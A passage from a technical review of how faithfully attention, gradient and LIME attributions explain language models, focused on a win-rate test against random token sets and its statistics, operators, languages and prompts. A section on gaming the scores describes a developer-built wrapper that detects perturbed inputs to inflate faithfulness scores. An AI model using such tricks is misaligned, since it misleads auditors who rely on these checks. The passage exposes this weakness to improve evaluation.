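A negative denominator is worse because it reverses the ranking. Suppose the empty input scores 0.85 and the full text 0.78. A rationale that gives a probability of 0.80 has an NSR of 0.71, while a random set that gives only 0.60 scores 3.57 and ranks higher. Carton and colleagues set negative differences to zero and limit the rescaled scores to between 0 and 1, which prevents the reversal but leaves some scores undefined.

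Basu and Chakraborty mainly report win rates, which they describe as stable even when denominators are small. That is true as long as the denominator is positive, because the rationale and the random sets from one text share the same *s*(*x*) and *s*(∅), and rescaling doesn't change their order. The win rate therefore doesn't need NSR. Comparing *s*(*r*) directly with the random sets' probabilities gives the same win rate when the denominator is positive and avoids reversing the order when it is negative.

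### What the statistics can detect

The film review's 92% win rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random choice would do as well about one time in ten (*p* = 0.098). With 50 random sets, a rationale must beat at least 49 of them for its *p*-value to fall below 0.05. The smallest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02.

The added 1 in the formula prevents *p*-values of zero, which matters when researchers run many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's genetics example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each would, without it, produce about 30 *p*-values of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no later correction could remove those false findings.

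Running many tests also produces false positives when the *p*-values are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports more than 30 tests, of which exactly two had a *p*-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two. Basu and Chakraborty test 500 examples per dataset and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 10% of the significant results. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position *i* at which:

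*p*ᵢ ≤ 0.10 × *i* / 500

Every example up to that position counts as significant. Since no *p*-value can be below 1/51, the condition can't hold until *i* reaches 98.04. The correction therefore finds either no significant examples or at least 99 of them. The most direct way to reach 99 is for that many rationales to beat all 50 of their random sets, when chance would produce only about 10. More random sets make the test more sensitive:

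| Random sets per example | Smallest possible *p* | Examples reaching it by chance, out of 500 | Fewest examples that can be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0196 | 10 | 99 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 | 50 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4,999 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 1 |

The compute required grows in proportion to the number of random sets, because each set needs its own run of the model. Basu and Chakraborty already cite the fiftyfold increase as a limitation.

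A less demanding approach is to run one test on the whole dataset. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) measures the gap between attribution order and random order in each of 30 series of sales figures, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero. The attributions clearly beat random order overall, though individual series could differ substantially from the average.

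Average win rates can be tested the same way. If a method is no better than chance, each example's win rate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, apart from ties. The average over 500 independent examples has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a true average of 55% would be easy to detect, even if no single example were significant after the correction.

### The results for BERT

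This arithmetic changes how to read Basu and Chakraborty's BERT results, which are based on 100 random sets per example. The table gives each method's average sufficiency score, where higher is better, and the share of examples that were significant. MultiRC, like BoolQ, consists of questions about passages.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.398 (0%) | 0.394 (0%) | 0.492 (0%) | 0.617 (11.4%) |
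| IMDB | 0.385 (33.2%) | 0.519 (57.4%) | 0.149 (0%) | 0.182 (0%) |
| e-SNLI | 0.352 (0%) | 0.383 (0%) | 0.406 (0%) | 0.450 (0%) |
| BoolQ | 0.066 (0%) | 0.071 (0%) | 0.070 (0%) | 0.058 (0%) |
| MultiRC | 0.103 (0%) | 0.079 (0%) | 0.071 (0%) | 0.068 (0%) |

Seventeen of the 20 rates for BERT are 0%, but a rate of 0% is weak evidence that a method failed. With 500 examples and 100 random sets, the correction can't give a rate between 0% and 10%, and the three positive rates are all above 10%. A method could score 0% even if 49 of its rationales beat every one of their random sets, about ten times the number expected by chance.

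The positive rates are much more informative. LIME's 11.4% on SST-2 is 57 examples, and the correction could have stopped at 57 only if each of those rationales beat all 100 of its random sets. The table shows again why raw scores mislead. Integrated gradients scored 0.492 on SST-2 but had no significant examples, while attention scored 0.385 on IMDB and had 166 significant examples.

### Verdict bands

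For text generators, Basu and Chakraborty call attributions faithful when their average win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful at 55–60%, near-random at 50–55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

Under these bands, a method that wins 51% of the time is near-random and one that wins 49% is anti-faithful, although 500 examples can't distinguish either rate from chance. Of the 56 combinations of model, task and method tested on English text under deletion, 18 fell below 50%. Four of those were within 2.5 points of 50%, a gap that chance could easily produce. A chart in the same paper uses "anti-faithful" only for win rates below 40%, and only two of the 18 are that low.

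The published 95% confidence intervals extend 1.8 to 5.5 points on either side of the win rate. Two of the bands are only 5 points wide, so many results could belong in a neighbouring band. It therefore helps to look at the win rate and its interval before the label.

Win rate and effect size can also rank results differently. On e-SNLI, one gradient result has a higher win rate than one attention result (97.2% versus 86.4%) but a smaller effect size (2.50 versus 3.77).

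### How long the rationale should be

The choice of 20% is a compromise, and the winner can depend on it. Basu and Chakraborty varied the rationale's length for GPT-2 and for LFM2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, on German and French text. These are some of the win rates:

| Model, language and method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, German, attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
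| GPT-2, German, gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| LFM2, French, attention | 76.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| LFM2, French, gradient | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

For GPT-2 on German text, the gradient leads by 7 points with a 10% rationale and trails by 25 points with a 50% one. The experiment included no English tasks, so it gives little support for using a 20% rationale on them. With a 20% rationale, GPT-2's attention win rate on French was 49.0% in this experiment but 15.8% in the paper's main results, so something other than the rationale's length must have differed.

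A fixed percentage also covers more words in longer texts. At the median lengths in *Normalized AOPC*, 20% is about four words of an SST-2 sentence and 26 words of an IMDB review. The share that human annotators mark varies too. In the datasets that Carton and colleagues studied, it averaged 11.3% of the words in long film reviews and 34.6% in short ones.

One solution is to report scores at several lengths, as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* does, or an average over all lengths. Everything under comparison must use the same length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares methods that select single tokens with methods that select whole phrases, which contain more tokens. It therefore matches the number of perturbed tokens across methods and uses a random baseline of the same average size.

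### Testing dependence as well

ICE's token test measures only sufficiency, so it can show that a rationale preserves the prediction better than random tokens do, but not that the model depended on the rationale. A comprehensiveness version would remove the rationale and count how many random token sets cause a smaller drop in the prediction score when removed. It could use the same procedure and would change less of the text than the current test does.

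Two more small models from *Normalized AOPC* show what it would add. Each has four features, all present. The first adds 0.7 if feature 1 *or* feature 2 is present, and 0.3 if feature 3 *or* feature 4 is. The second adds the same amounts only if *both* features in the pair are present. Both models output 1.0 on the full input. Now take feature 1 alone as the rationale:

| Model | Output with only feature 1 | Fall when feature 1 is removed |
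|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both features are needed | 0 | 0.7 |

In the second model, no single feature preserves any of the output, so every one-feature rationale ties and gets a win rate of 0% for sufficiency. Phrases such as "not good" could cause the same failure in text. Comprehensiveness correctly ranks features 1 and 2 above the others in this model. It fails in the first model because when one feature is removed, the other makes up for it, just as "liked" can stand in for "great" in a review that contains both. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises the same objection to removing steps from a model's written reasoning.

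The two tests also disagree on real models. On FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues' gradient rationales were worse than random for sufficiency (0.136 against 0.122, where lower is better) but better than random for comprehensiveness (0.059 against 0.034, where higher is better). *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found a similar split on Llama 3.1 70B, where Grad-ELLM had the best average on a measure based on comprehensiveness but not on one based on sufficiency. A high ICE win rate is therefore evidence for only one of the two properties that most people expect an important word to have.

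### How often ICE and ERASER disagree

Basu and Chakraborty found that ICE's verdicts disagreed with those from ERASER's scores in 53 of 120 configurations (44%). Their comparison used steps in a model's written reasoning, not tokens, so it doesn't show how often the two approaches would disagree about attention or gradients. Nor does disagreement alone show which verdict is right.

Basu and Chakraborty provide direct evidence that results for steps don't carry over to tokens. On 50 school mathematics problems, they measured how often removing part of the reasoning affected a DeepSeek model more than removing a random part. The score was 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for steps.

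DeYoung and colleagues published scores for random orderings, so the ICE paper's description of ERASER as having no random baselines isn't quite right. ICE adds a comparison of each rationale with random token sets from the same text, along with a measure of uncertainty.

### Gaming the scores

A developer can also raise perturbation scores without improving anything. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a wrapper built around an ordinary BERT classifier. The wrapper contains a second model that classifies each input as a normal text, a rationale by itself, or a text with its rationale removed. It passes normal texts to the original classifier. For a rationale by itself, it returns a confidence of 1 for the original prediction, and for a text without its rationale, it returns 0.

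On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 and the explanations of normal texts didn't change, but comprehensiveness rose sharply:

| Rationale | Original comprehensiveness | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights scored better with the wrapper than any real method did without it. This works because rationales and texts with gaps look so different from normal reviews that a model can treat them separately. Few developers would build such a wrapper by accident, but Hase and colleagues pointed out that chance differences between training runs can also shift the scores.

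An evaluator trained on masked text can still score a rationale highly when its words were chosen without examining how the classifier made its prediction. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the label from the rationale alone. As rationales, they used words that were common under the predicted label in the training data. With ten such words, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full texts. With 100 words, its accuracy nearly matched the classifier's.

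Random baselines offer some protection against the wrapper. If it misclassifies random token sets as rationales, they also score 1, every comparison ties, and the win rate falls to zero. But a developer who knew about the test could train the wrapper to give random sets low scores, which would raise the win rate towards 100%. An auditor who receives a model from someone with a stake in the result should therefore not rely on its win rate alone.

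## Attention and gradients compared on four text tasks under two operators

Basu and Chakraborty used the win-rate test to compare attention and gradients in seven text generators on four English datasets, under both deletion and retrieval infill. They took 500 examples from each dataset and compared each 20% rationale with 50 random token sets. Attention usually beat gradients under deletion, but often by a small margin. In one case, changing the operator turned attention's small lead into a deficit of 41 points.

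### Models, tasks and attribution methods

The seven models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The tested versions of GPT-2, LFM2 and Llama 3.1 are base models, trained only to continue text. Those of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek were also trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. None is a purpose-built classifier, so each has to be prompted for a label. For a sentiment task, the prompt contains an instruction, the review and the word "Sentiment:", and the model's continuation is its answer.

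The datasets differ in length and in the kind of evidence that determines the label:

- SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative. A 20% rationale is typically about four words.
- IMDB has the same two labels but uses whole reviews. The experiment cut them off at 512 tokens, so a rationale can contain about 100 tokens.
- e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences. The model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, so the label depends on how the sentences relate.
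- AG News contains short news items, which the model sorts into world news, sport, business, or science and technology.

Basu and Chakraborty averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, so a head that contributes almost nothing to the answer counts as much as one that determines it. They acknowledge that specific layers or heads might give better results. They call the other method "gradient" without specifying whether it is the gradient norm, input × gradient or something else. Gradient norm and input × gradient can perform differently, as they did in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewriting test.

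The experiment also left out integrated gradients for models with 7 billion or more parameters because the method needed too much memory. The results therefore compare one simple version of attention with one simple version of the gradient.

### Win rates under deletion

Each cell gives attention's win rate first and the gradient's second, in percent, where chance is about 50.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
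|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
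| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |
| Average | 57.2 / 47.1 | 68.8 / 64.7 | 73.5 / 59.4 | 56.4 / 48.5 |

Attention beat the gradient in all seven models on SST-2, by an average of 10 points. Part of that lead is due to the gradient doing worse than random in five of the models. Attention averaged only 7 points above random, so in a typical model, the four words with the most attention preserved the prediction only slightly more often than four words picked at random.

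On IMDB, the model mattered far more than the method. Attention's win rate ranged from 44.0% for GPT-2 to 94.9% for Qwen, while the average difference between the methods was 4 points. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the two methods converge on long text. This fits six of the models, whose gaps were at most 5.4 points, but attention led by 14.4 points in DeepSeek. The gradient did better only in LFM2.

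The differences between attention and gradients were largest on e-SNLI. Attention led by more than 20 points in four models. The main exception was Llama 3.1, where the gradient had a win rate of 97.2%, the highest in the experiment, compared with 85.2% for attention. A developer who used attention for every sentence-pair task would therefore have chosen the weaker method for Llama 3.1.

Neither method did well on AG News. Attention led in six models, but it exceeded 60% only in GPT-2 and Qwen, and the gradient did so only in Mistral. A news item about football may mention a team, a league, a score and a stadium, so even a random set of tokens often contains enough to identify the topic. This makes it harder for any method to do better than random selection.

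Attention therefore won 25 of the 28 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, the same one would win on all seven models for a given dataset about once in 64 times, and on at least six about once in eight. These odds treat the models as independent, which overstates the evidence because all seven were tested on the same texts. Even so, the consistency across four datasets makes it likely that attention has a real advantage on this test. Individual leads are less certain, since seven of the 28 gaps are below 5 points and the published confidence intervals extend up to 5.5 points on either side of a win rate.

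### What changes under retrieval infill

The next table gives attention's win rates when the operator replaces the other 80% of tokens instead of deleting them. The change from deletion is in brackets.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.4 (−8.2) | 38.3 (−5.7) | 68.2 (+4.2) | 73.2 (+2.4) |
| LFM2 | 45.5 (+0.1) | 49.4 (−0.9) | 65.5 (−1.1) | 51.1 (−5.9) |
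| Llama 3.2 | 52.7 (−0.5) | 91.8 (+20.5) | 42.6 (−43.8) | 56.9 (+0.9) |
| Llama 3.1 | 51.5 (−1.7) | 75.3 (+22.8) | 74.0 (−11.2) | 49.4 (+1.9) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 (−8.8) | 96.3 (+1.4) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 59.8 (−2.4) |
| Mistral | 56.1 (−1.4) | 89.8 (+6.0) | 67.5 (−3.6) | 42.7 (−9.0) |
| DeepSeek | 53.9 (−8.3) | 80.5 (−4.1) | 65.5 (+1.8) | 46.7 (−2.7) |
| Average | 53.1 (−4.1) | 74.5 (+5.7) | 65.8 (−7.6) | 54.3 (−2.1) |

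Basu and Chakraborty report that attention still beat the gradient on SST-2 under infill. But attention stayed below 60% for every model, and for four of the seven it was between 50% and 55%, barely better than random.

The largest change between operators was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention's score fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infill, while the gradient's stayed nearly the same, at 83.7% and 83.4%. For this model and task, an auditor would have slightly preferred attention using deletion alone but rejected it using infill alone.

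The gradient's score stayed stable, so infill didn't simply stop Llama 3.2 from handling sentence pairs. The problem must lie with the tokens that attention selected. They might include punctuation that helps the model process a shortened text but has little to do with how the two sentences relate. Listing the selected tokens would test this.

Llama 3.2's result on e-SNLI is also unusual. Attention's score on that dataset fell by 11.2 points in Llama 3.1 and changed by less than 5 points in each of the other five models. Across the three short-text datasets, deletion gave the higher score in 14 of 21 cases. The median difference was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6, or 2.7 without Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI.

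Switching operators moved attention across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 cases:

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0 | 51.1 |

Only two of these five moved by more than 10 points. With all four of ICE's verdict bands, nine of the 28 labels change, including the one for LFM2 on IMDB, which moved only from 50.3% to 49.4%. Counts of changed verdicts therefore depend heavily on where the thresholds are. The size of the gap is a better guide. It suggests the operator usually makes a modest difference on these tasks but occasionally a decisive one. An auditor could not have predicted the decisive cases from these results.

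Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both operators and treating the two scores as bounds when they disagree. But "bounds" suggests one true value between 42.6% and 86.4%, and the experiment provides no evidence for one. Shanklin and colleagues offer a better way to interpret the disagreement by distinguishing errors in measuring a fixed target from choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. On that view, deletion measures whether the rationale supports the prediction in a much shorter text, and infill measures whether it does so among unrelated words, so the two scores can both be right. Shilpika and colleagues make the related point that deletion scores for different methods should be compared only under identical perturbations.

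### Does text length explain the direction?

Deletion tended to give higher win rates than infill on the short texts, but infill gave higher rates on IMDB in four of seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review severely degrades the input, whereas infill keeps the review at its natural length.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same damage affects both the random token sets and the rationale. If degradation makes the model's output noisier, it should pull win rates towards 50%, whether they were above or below it. The IMDB results mostly fit this prediction. Infill moved Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen and Mistral further above 50%, and GPT-2 further below, from 44.0% to 38.3%. LFM2 stayed at chance under both operators, and DeepSeek was the one clear exception.

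SST-2 and IMDB are both sentiment tasks about films, so comparing them partly isolates the effect of length. But the two Llama models account for the whole average rise on IMDB. Across the other five models, infill lowered attention's win rate by an average of 0.7 points. With only one long dataset, the evidence that length determines whether infill raises or lowers attention's win rate is weak. Running both operators on IMDB reviews cut to several lengths would be a much stronger test.

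### Results worse than random

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50%, which ICE classes as anti-faithful. The gradient failed to beat random tokens in 14 of its 28 combinations of model and dataset, mostly on SST-2 and AG News. Attention had four anti-faithful results under deletion and seven under infill.

Most of these scores are only moderately low. The clearest failure is the gradient in GPT-2 on e-SNLI, at 29.5%, followed by DeepSeek on AG News, at 39.1%. Those rationales scored 0.72 and 0.53 standard deviations below the average random set.

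Basu and Chakraborty looked at four SST-2 sentences on which Llama 3.1's gradient rationale lost to every random set:

| Words that carry the sentiment | Word the gradient selected | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, witty, seductive | a | −2.3 |
| tender, heartfelt drama | a | −1.1 |
| fast, funny, enjoyable | a | −2.3 |
| high comedy, poignance | uses | −2.8 |

Each rationale scored well below the average of its random sets, so ties, which can also produce a win rate of 0%, don't explain the result here. The model's prediction weakened more when these words were kept than when random ones were.

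Basu and Chakraborty describe the pattern as a preference for function words at the start of a sentence. The fourth example suggests that position may matter more than the type of word, since "uses" is a verb. In a text generator, every later token can take in information from the first one, so a small change there can affect many later calculations. That would give the first word a large gradient regardless of the word's meaning.

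*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) investigates such preferences for particular words and positions in a controlled setting, where models should not have learned to associate any word or position with a class. If an attribution method still favours certain words or positions, the preference can't reflect a useful signal in the training data. The paper also anticipates that two perturbation tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, may fail to show that an attribution is wrong when a model doesn't rely on any specific words.

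The four sentences are extreme cases. Llama 3.1's gradient won 46.0% of the time across SST-2, so many other rationales must have done much better. An average near 50% can result from a mix of very good and very bad explanations, and a developer looking at one highlighted sentence cannot tell which kind of explanation it shows.

### Does agreement between operators confirm a result?

Basu and Chakraborty also use these four sentences as evidence that agreement between operators is a reliable signal, because deletion and infill both gave win rates of 0% on all of them. The operators also agreed on results that looked clearly faithful, such as Llama 3.1's gradient on e-SNLI (97.2% and 90.1%) and Qwen's attention on IMDB (94.9% and 96.3%).

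The outcomes of these cases are less independently verifiable than the paper claims. In the four sentences, the paper concludes that the gradient chose badly because a person can see that "gorgeous" matters more than "a". That is a judgement of plausibility and can't establish what the model used. For the positive cases, the main evidence of faithfulness is the high win rate itself. Even if every label were right, we could infer little from a handful of extreme cases about intermediate ones such as Qwen on SST-2, where the operators gave 68.4% and 59.6%.

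Agreement between deletion and infill is still useful because they damage a text in different ways. If a rationale beats random sets under both, the result is less likely to be due to one kind of damage. But both operators test only sufficiency and give the model text it would never normally receive, and they could agree because of these shared limitations.

### Six other languages

The same test on sentiment datasets in six other languages gave more variable results. Each cell in this table shows attention's win rate under deletion, then under infill.

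| Model | French | German | Hindi | Chinese | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.8 / 23.9 | 49.1 / 52.2 | 65.4 / 68.8 | 57.5 / 50.0 | 29.7 / 43.2 | 62.4 / 71.7 |
| LFM2 | 59.6 / 65.1 | 48.6 / 51.6 | 62.3 / 66.1 | 52.7 / 58.3 | 73.7 / 65.6 | 69.0 / 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 44.9 / 39.7 | 49.0 / 46.2 | 53.7 / 52.3 | 58.3 / 52.9 | 59.2 / 54.8 | 37.1 / 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 80.8 / 81.8 | 39.1 / 35.1 | 44.6 / 35.1 | 49.1 / 37.3 | 73.0 / 70.3 | 63.4 / 44.8 |
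| Qwen 2.5 | 62.6 / 62.3 | 82.7 / 70.1 | 50.2 / 51.0 | 60.6 / 56.2 | 79.3 / 81.6 | 57.0 / 48.5 |
| Mistral | 53.5 / 51.0 | 65.6 / 55.5 | 53.1 / 51.3 | 60.2 / 50.0 | 57.2 / 53.1 | 72.6 / 62.9 |
| DeepSeek | 67.2 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 12.0 | 65.4 / none | 56.1 / none | 49.0 / 50.7 | none / 80.0 |

DeepSeek produced no valid results in three cases. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the two under infill to a tokenizer failure. A similar problem could explain its 12.0% on German, though they don't say so.

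The operator made a larger difference here than in English. The median absolute gap between the two operators was 5.2 points, compared with about 3 across the four English datasets. Deletion gave the higher score in 25 of the 39 cases with results for both operators, but the direction varied with the model. Infill gave higher scores in ten of the 12 results for GPT-2 and LFM2, the two smallest models, and lower scores in all 12 for Llama 3.2 and Mistral. The English results don't split as clearly by model. Text length alone can't explain this pattern, because the direction differs between models on the same texts.

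Attention also led less consistently than in English, where it was ahead in nearly every case. Under deletion, the gradient scored 13 to 17 points higher in several cases, including LFM2 on French and Chinese, Llama 3.1 on Chinese and Mistral on Turkish. For Mistral on Arabic, attention led 72.6% to 39.9%.

How finely a model splits foreign text does not seem to explain the differences in win rate. A tokenizer built mainly for English may break one Hindi word into many fragments, which spreads the word's importance thinly across them. But GPT-2's win rate was 65.4% for Hindi, where it used 8.1 times as many tokens per character as for English, and 15.8% for French, where the ratio was 1.8.

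The datasets also differ in content. The French texts are film reviews, the German ones are customer comments from social media, and the Arabic ones are tweets. GPT-2's score was more than 30 points higher on the German dataset than on the French one. To separate language from content, Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated 200 SST-2 sentences into French and German. GPT-2's win rate on these was 37.6% in French and 34.1% in German, so the original gap probably comes from the texts rather than the languages.

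The translated results are still far below GPT-2's 60.6% on the English SST-2 data, so language or translation quality seems to affect this model's results even when the content is the same. GPT-2 learned from mostly English text and may be bad at the task in French and German. The results are a good reason not to assume that an attribution method validated in English will work in another language, but they don't support a ranking of languages.

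### Prompt wording

A developer who uses a text generator as a classifier also has to decide how to phrase the request. Basu and Chakraborty tested 14 combinations of prompt and dataset with GPT-2:

| Dataset and prompt | Accuracy | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, standard | 52% | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| SST-2, minimal | 59% | 43.4 | 55.2 |
| SST-2, question | 72% | 47.3 | 46.3 |
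| SST-2, completion | 64% | 67.5 | 64.6 |
| SST-2, quoted | 74% | 60.3 | 50.3 |
| IMDB, standard | 42% | 60.2 | 58.1 |
| IMDB, rating | 2% | 34.8 | 33.2 |
| IMDB, yes or no | 20% | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| AG News, standard | 47% | 71.1 | 48.8 |
| AG News, minimal | 65% | 62.8 | 67.9 |
| AG News, question | 73% | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| e-SNLI, standard | 31% | 63.7 | 14.7 |
| e-SNLI, verb | 31% | 95.5 | 24.0 |
| e-SNLI, true/false/unknown | 34% | 65.9 | 68.6 |

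On SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% when only the prompt changed. This 29-point range is more than three times the effect of switching operators for the same model and dataset. Attention led under 11 of the 14 prompts, but the gradient led by 11.8 points under the minimal SST-2 prompt. A faithfulness result for a text generator therefore applies only to the prompt tested, and changing the prompt is a good reason to run the test again.

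A more basic problem is GPT-2's low accuracy, which was close to chance on e-SNLI under every prompt and well below chance on IMDB. Guessing would give about 33% on e-SNLI and about 50% on the two sentiment datasets. An accuracy of 2% on a two-way task is too low to come from guessing, so the model must have reversed almost every label or given answers that weren't valid labels.

Attention's best result in the table, 95.5%, came from an e-SNLI prompt under which GPT-2 was right only 31% of the time. An attribution can be faithful to a model that gets everything wrong, but if GPT-2 isn't comparing the two sentences in e-SNLI, its win rates don't measure how well attention explains such comparisons. GPT-2's results in the main experiment deserve less weight for the same reason.

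Some scores also differ from those in the main experiment. Under the standard prompt, attention scored 72.7% on SST-2 and 60.2% on IMDB, compared with 60.6% and 44.0% in the main experiment. Its e-SNLI and AG News scores match to within 0.3 points. If the main experiment used the same prompt, some undocumented difference changed the IMDB score by 16 points.

### Human-marked words

Basu and Chakraborty found a near-zero correlation between plausibility and faithfulness for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, a dataset in which human annotators marked the words that justify each label. For each example, they measured plausibility by dividing the number of tokens in both the rationale and the annotators' selection by the number in at least one of them. If a rationale contains four tokens, the annotators marked three, and two are the same, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. They correlated this overlap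 with the win rate across examples.

The lack of correlation is least informative for GPT-2, because a model that is guessing wouldn't be expected to rely on the words that justify the right answer. DeepSeek and Mistral provide better evidence, but neither had strong gradient results on this dataset (average win rates of 55.2% and 50.7%), and scores that vary mostly by chance can't correlate well with other measures.

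### Comparisons by other researchers

The ICE win rates have no known independent replication, but two other 2026 papers tested similar methods on Llama 3.1. Both used the 8-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, whereas Basu and Chakraborty used the base version.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares last-layer attention, several gradient methods and random scores on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Its tests zero out token embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. In earlier tests of this kind, a method that gave high scores to everything kept more of the text and so looked more faithful. The paper corrects this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of tokens on average. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.5 lowers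 their average from 0.7 to 0.53. ICE avoids the problem more simply, by giving every rationale the same number of tokens.

No method dominated on that paper's version of sufficiency, the property ICE measures. This fits poorly with attention's 25 wins out of 28. The two experiments combine attention weights and perturb the text differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but attention's advantage may be specific to ICE's setup.

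*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its own method with others on IMDB, factual recall and reading comprehension. The others include last-layer attention, attention averaged over layers, rollout, input × gradient and integrated gradients. It concludes that only its own method remained faithful across two very different kinds of task. The method's developers have an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with ICE's results that neither attention nor the gradient is reliable across tasks.

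All of these models are small and old by late 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019, Mistral 7B from 2023 and LFM2, the newest in the ICE experiment, from 2025. Basu and Chakraborty have not validated their test on models with 70 billion or more parameters. Win rates also varied so much among seven models of similar size that applying these rates to much larger models would be a guess.

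## Evidence from retraining, planted words and medical images

ICE's win rates come from one kind of test, which alters the inputs to an already trained model. If the best attribution method depends on the task, other kinds of test should show this too. Some train a new model on the altered data, so that it is familiar with altered inputs. Others plant words that decide the label, so that researchers know some of the words an attribution should highlight. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used small models, though later studies have criticised or extended several of them.

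### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a model's accuracy can fall on altered inputs mainly because those inputs are unfamiliar. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived.

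Their test, remove-and-retrain, works as follows:

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image with one attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-scoring pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare this with the accuracy after random removal.

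Removing the pixels that a faithful method ranks highest should lower a retrained model's accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random at every level of removal on all three image datasets Hooker and colleagues tested, though both had appeared to work without retraining. Only two methods clearly did better than random. Both add noise to the image 15 times and compute a gradient-based score each time, then one averages the squared scores and the other takes their variance.

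Squaring the scores without adding noise moved the gradient methods from below random to slightly above it. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so the gain probably came from pixels with large negative scores, which rank last without squaring.

Later work suggests that the test partly caused the poor results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated it on small images and found that accuracy held until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order integrated gradients ranked them. Methods with smoother maps did better, and smoothing another method's map improved its result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained model can fill in scattered gaps but not a whole missing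 patch.

### Recursive masking on eight datasets

Text also contains redundant information. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a model retrained with "great" masked can still learn from "liked", so a method that correctly identified "great" gets no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when accuracy doesn't fall, the removed features may have been unimportant or redundant.

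Madsen and colleagues address this by recomputing the attributions after each round of masking. They mask the top 10% of tokens, train a new model, score the remaining tokens with that model, and mask another 10%. If the new model has switched to relying on "liked", a faithful method should now rank "liked" highly, and the next round will remove it. They tested this on an artificial problem with 16 features, four of which carried the same information. The recursive version matched the ideal removal order, but the original did not.

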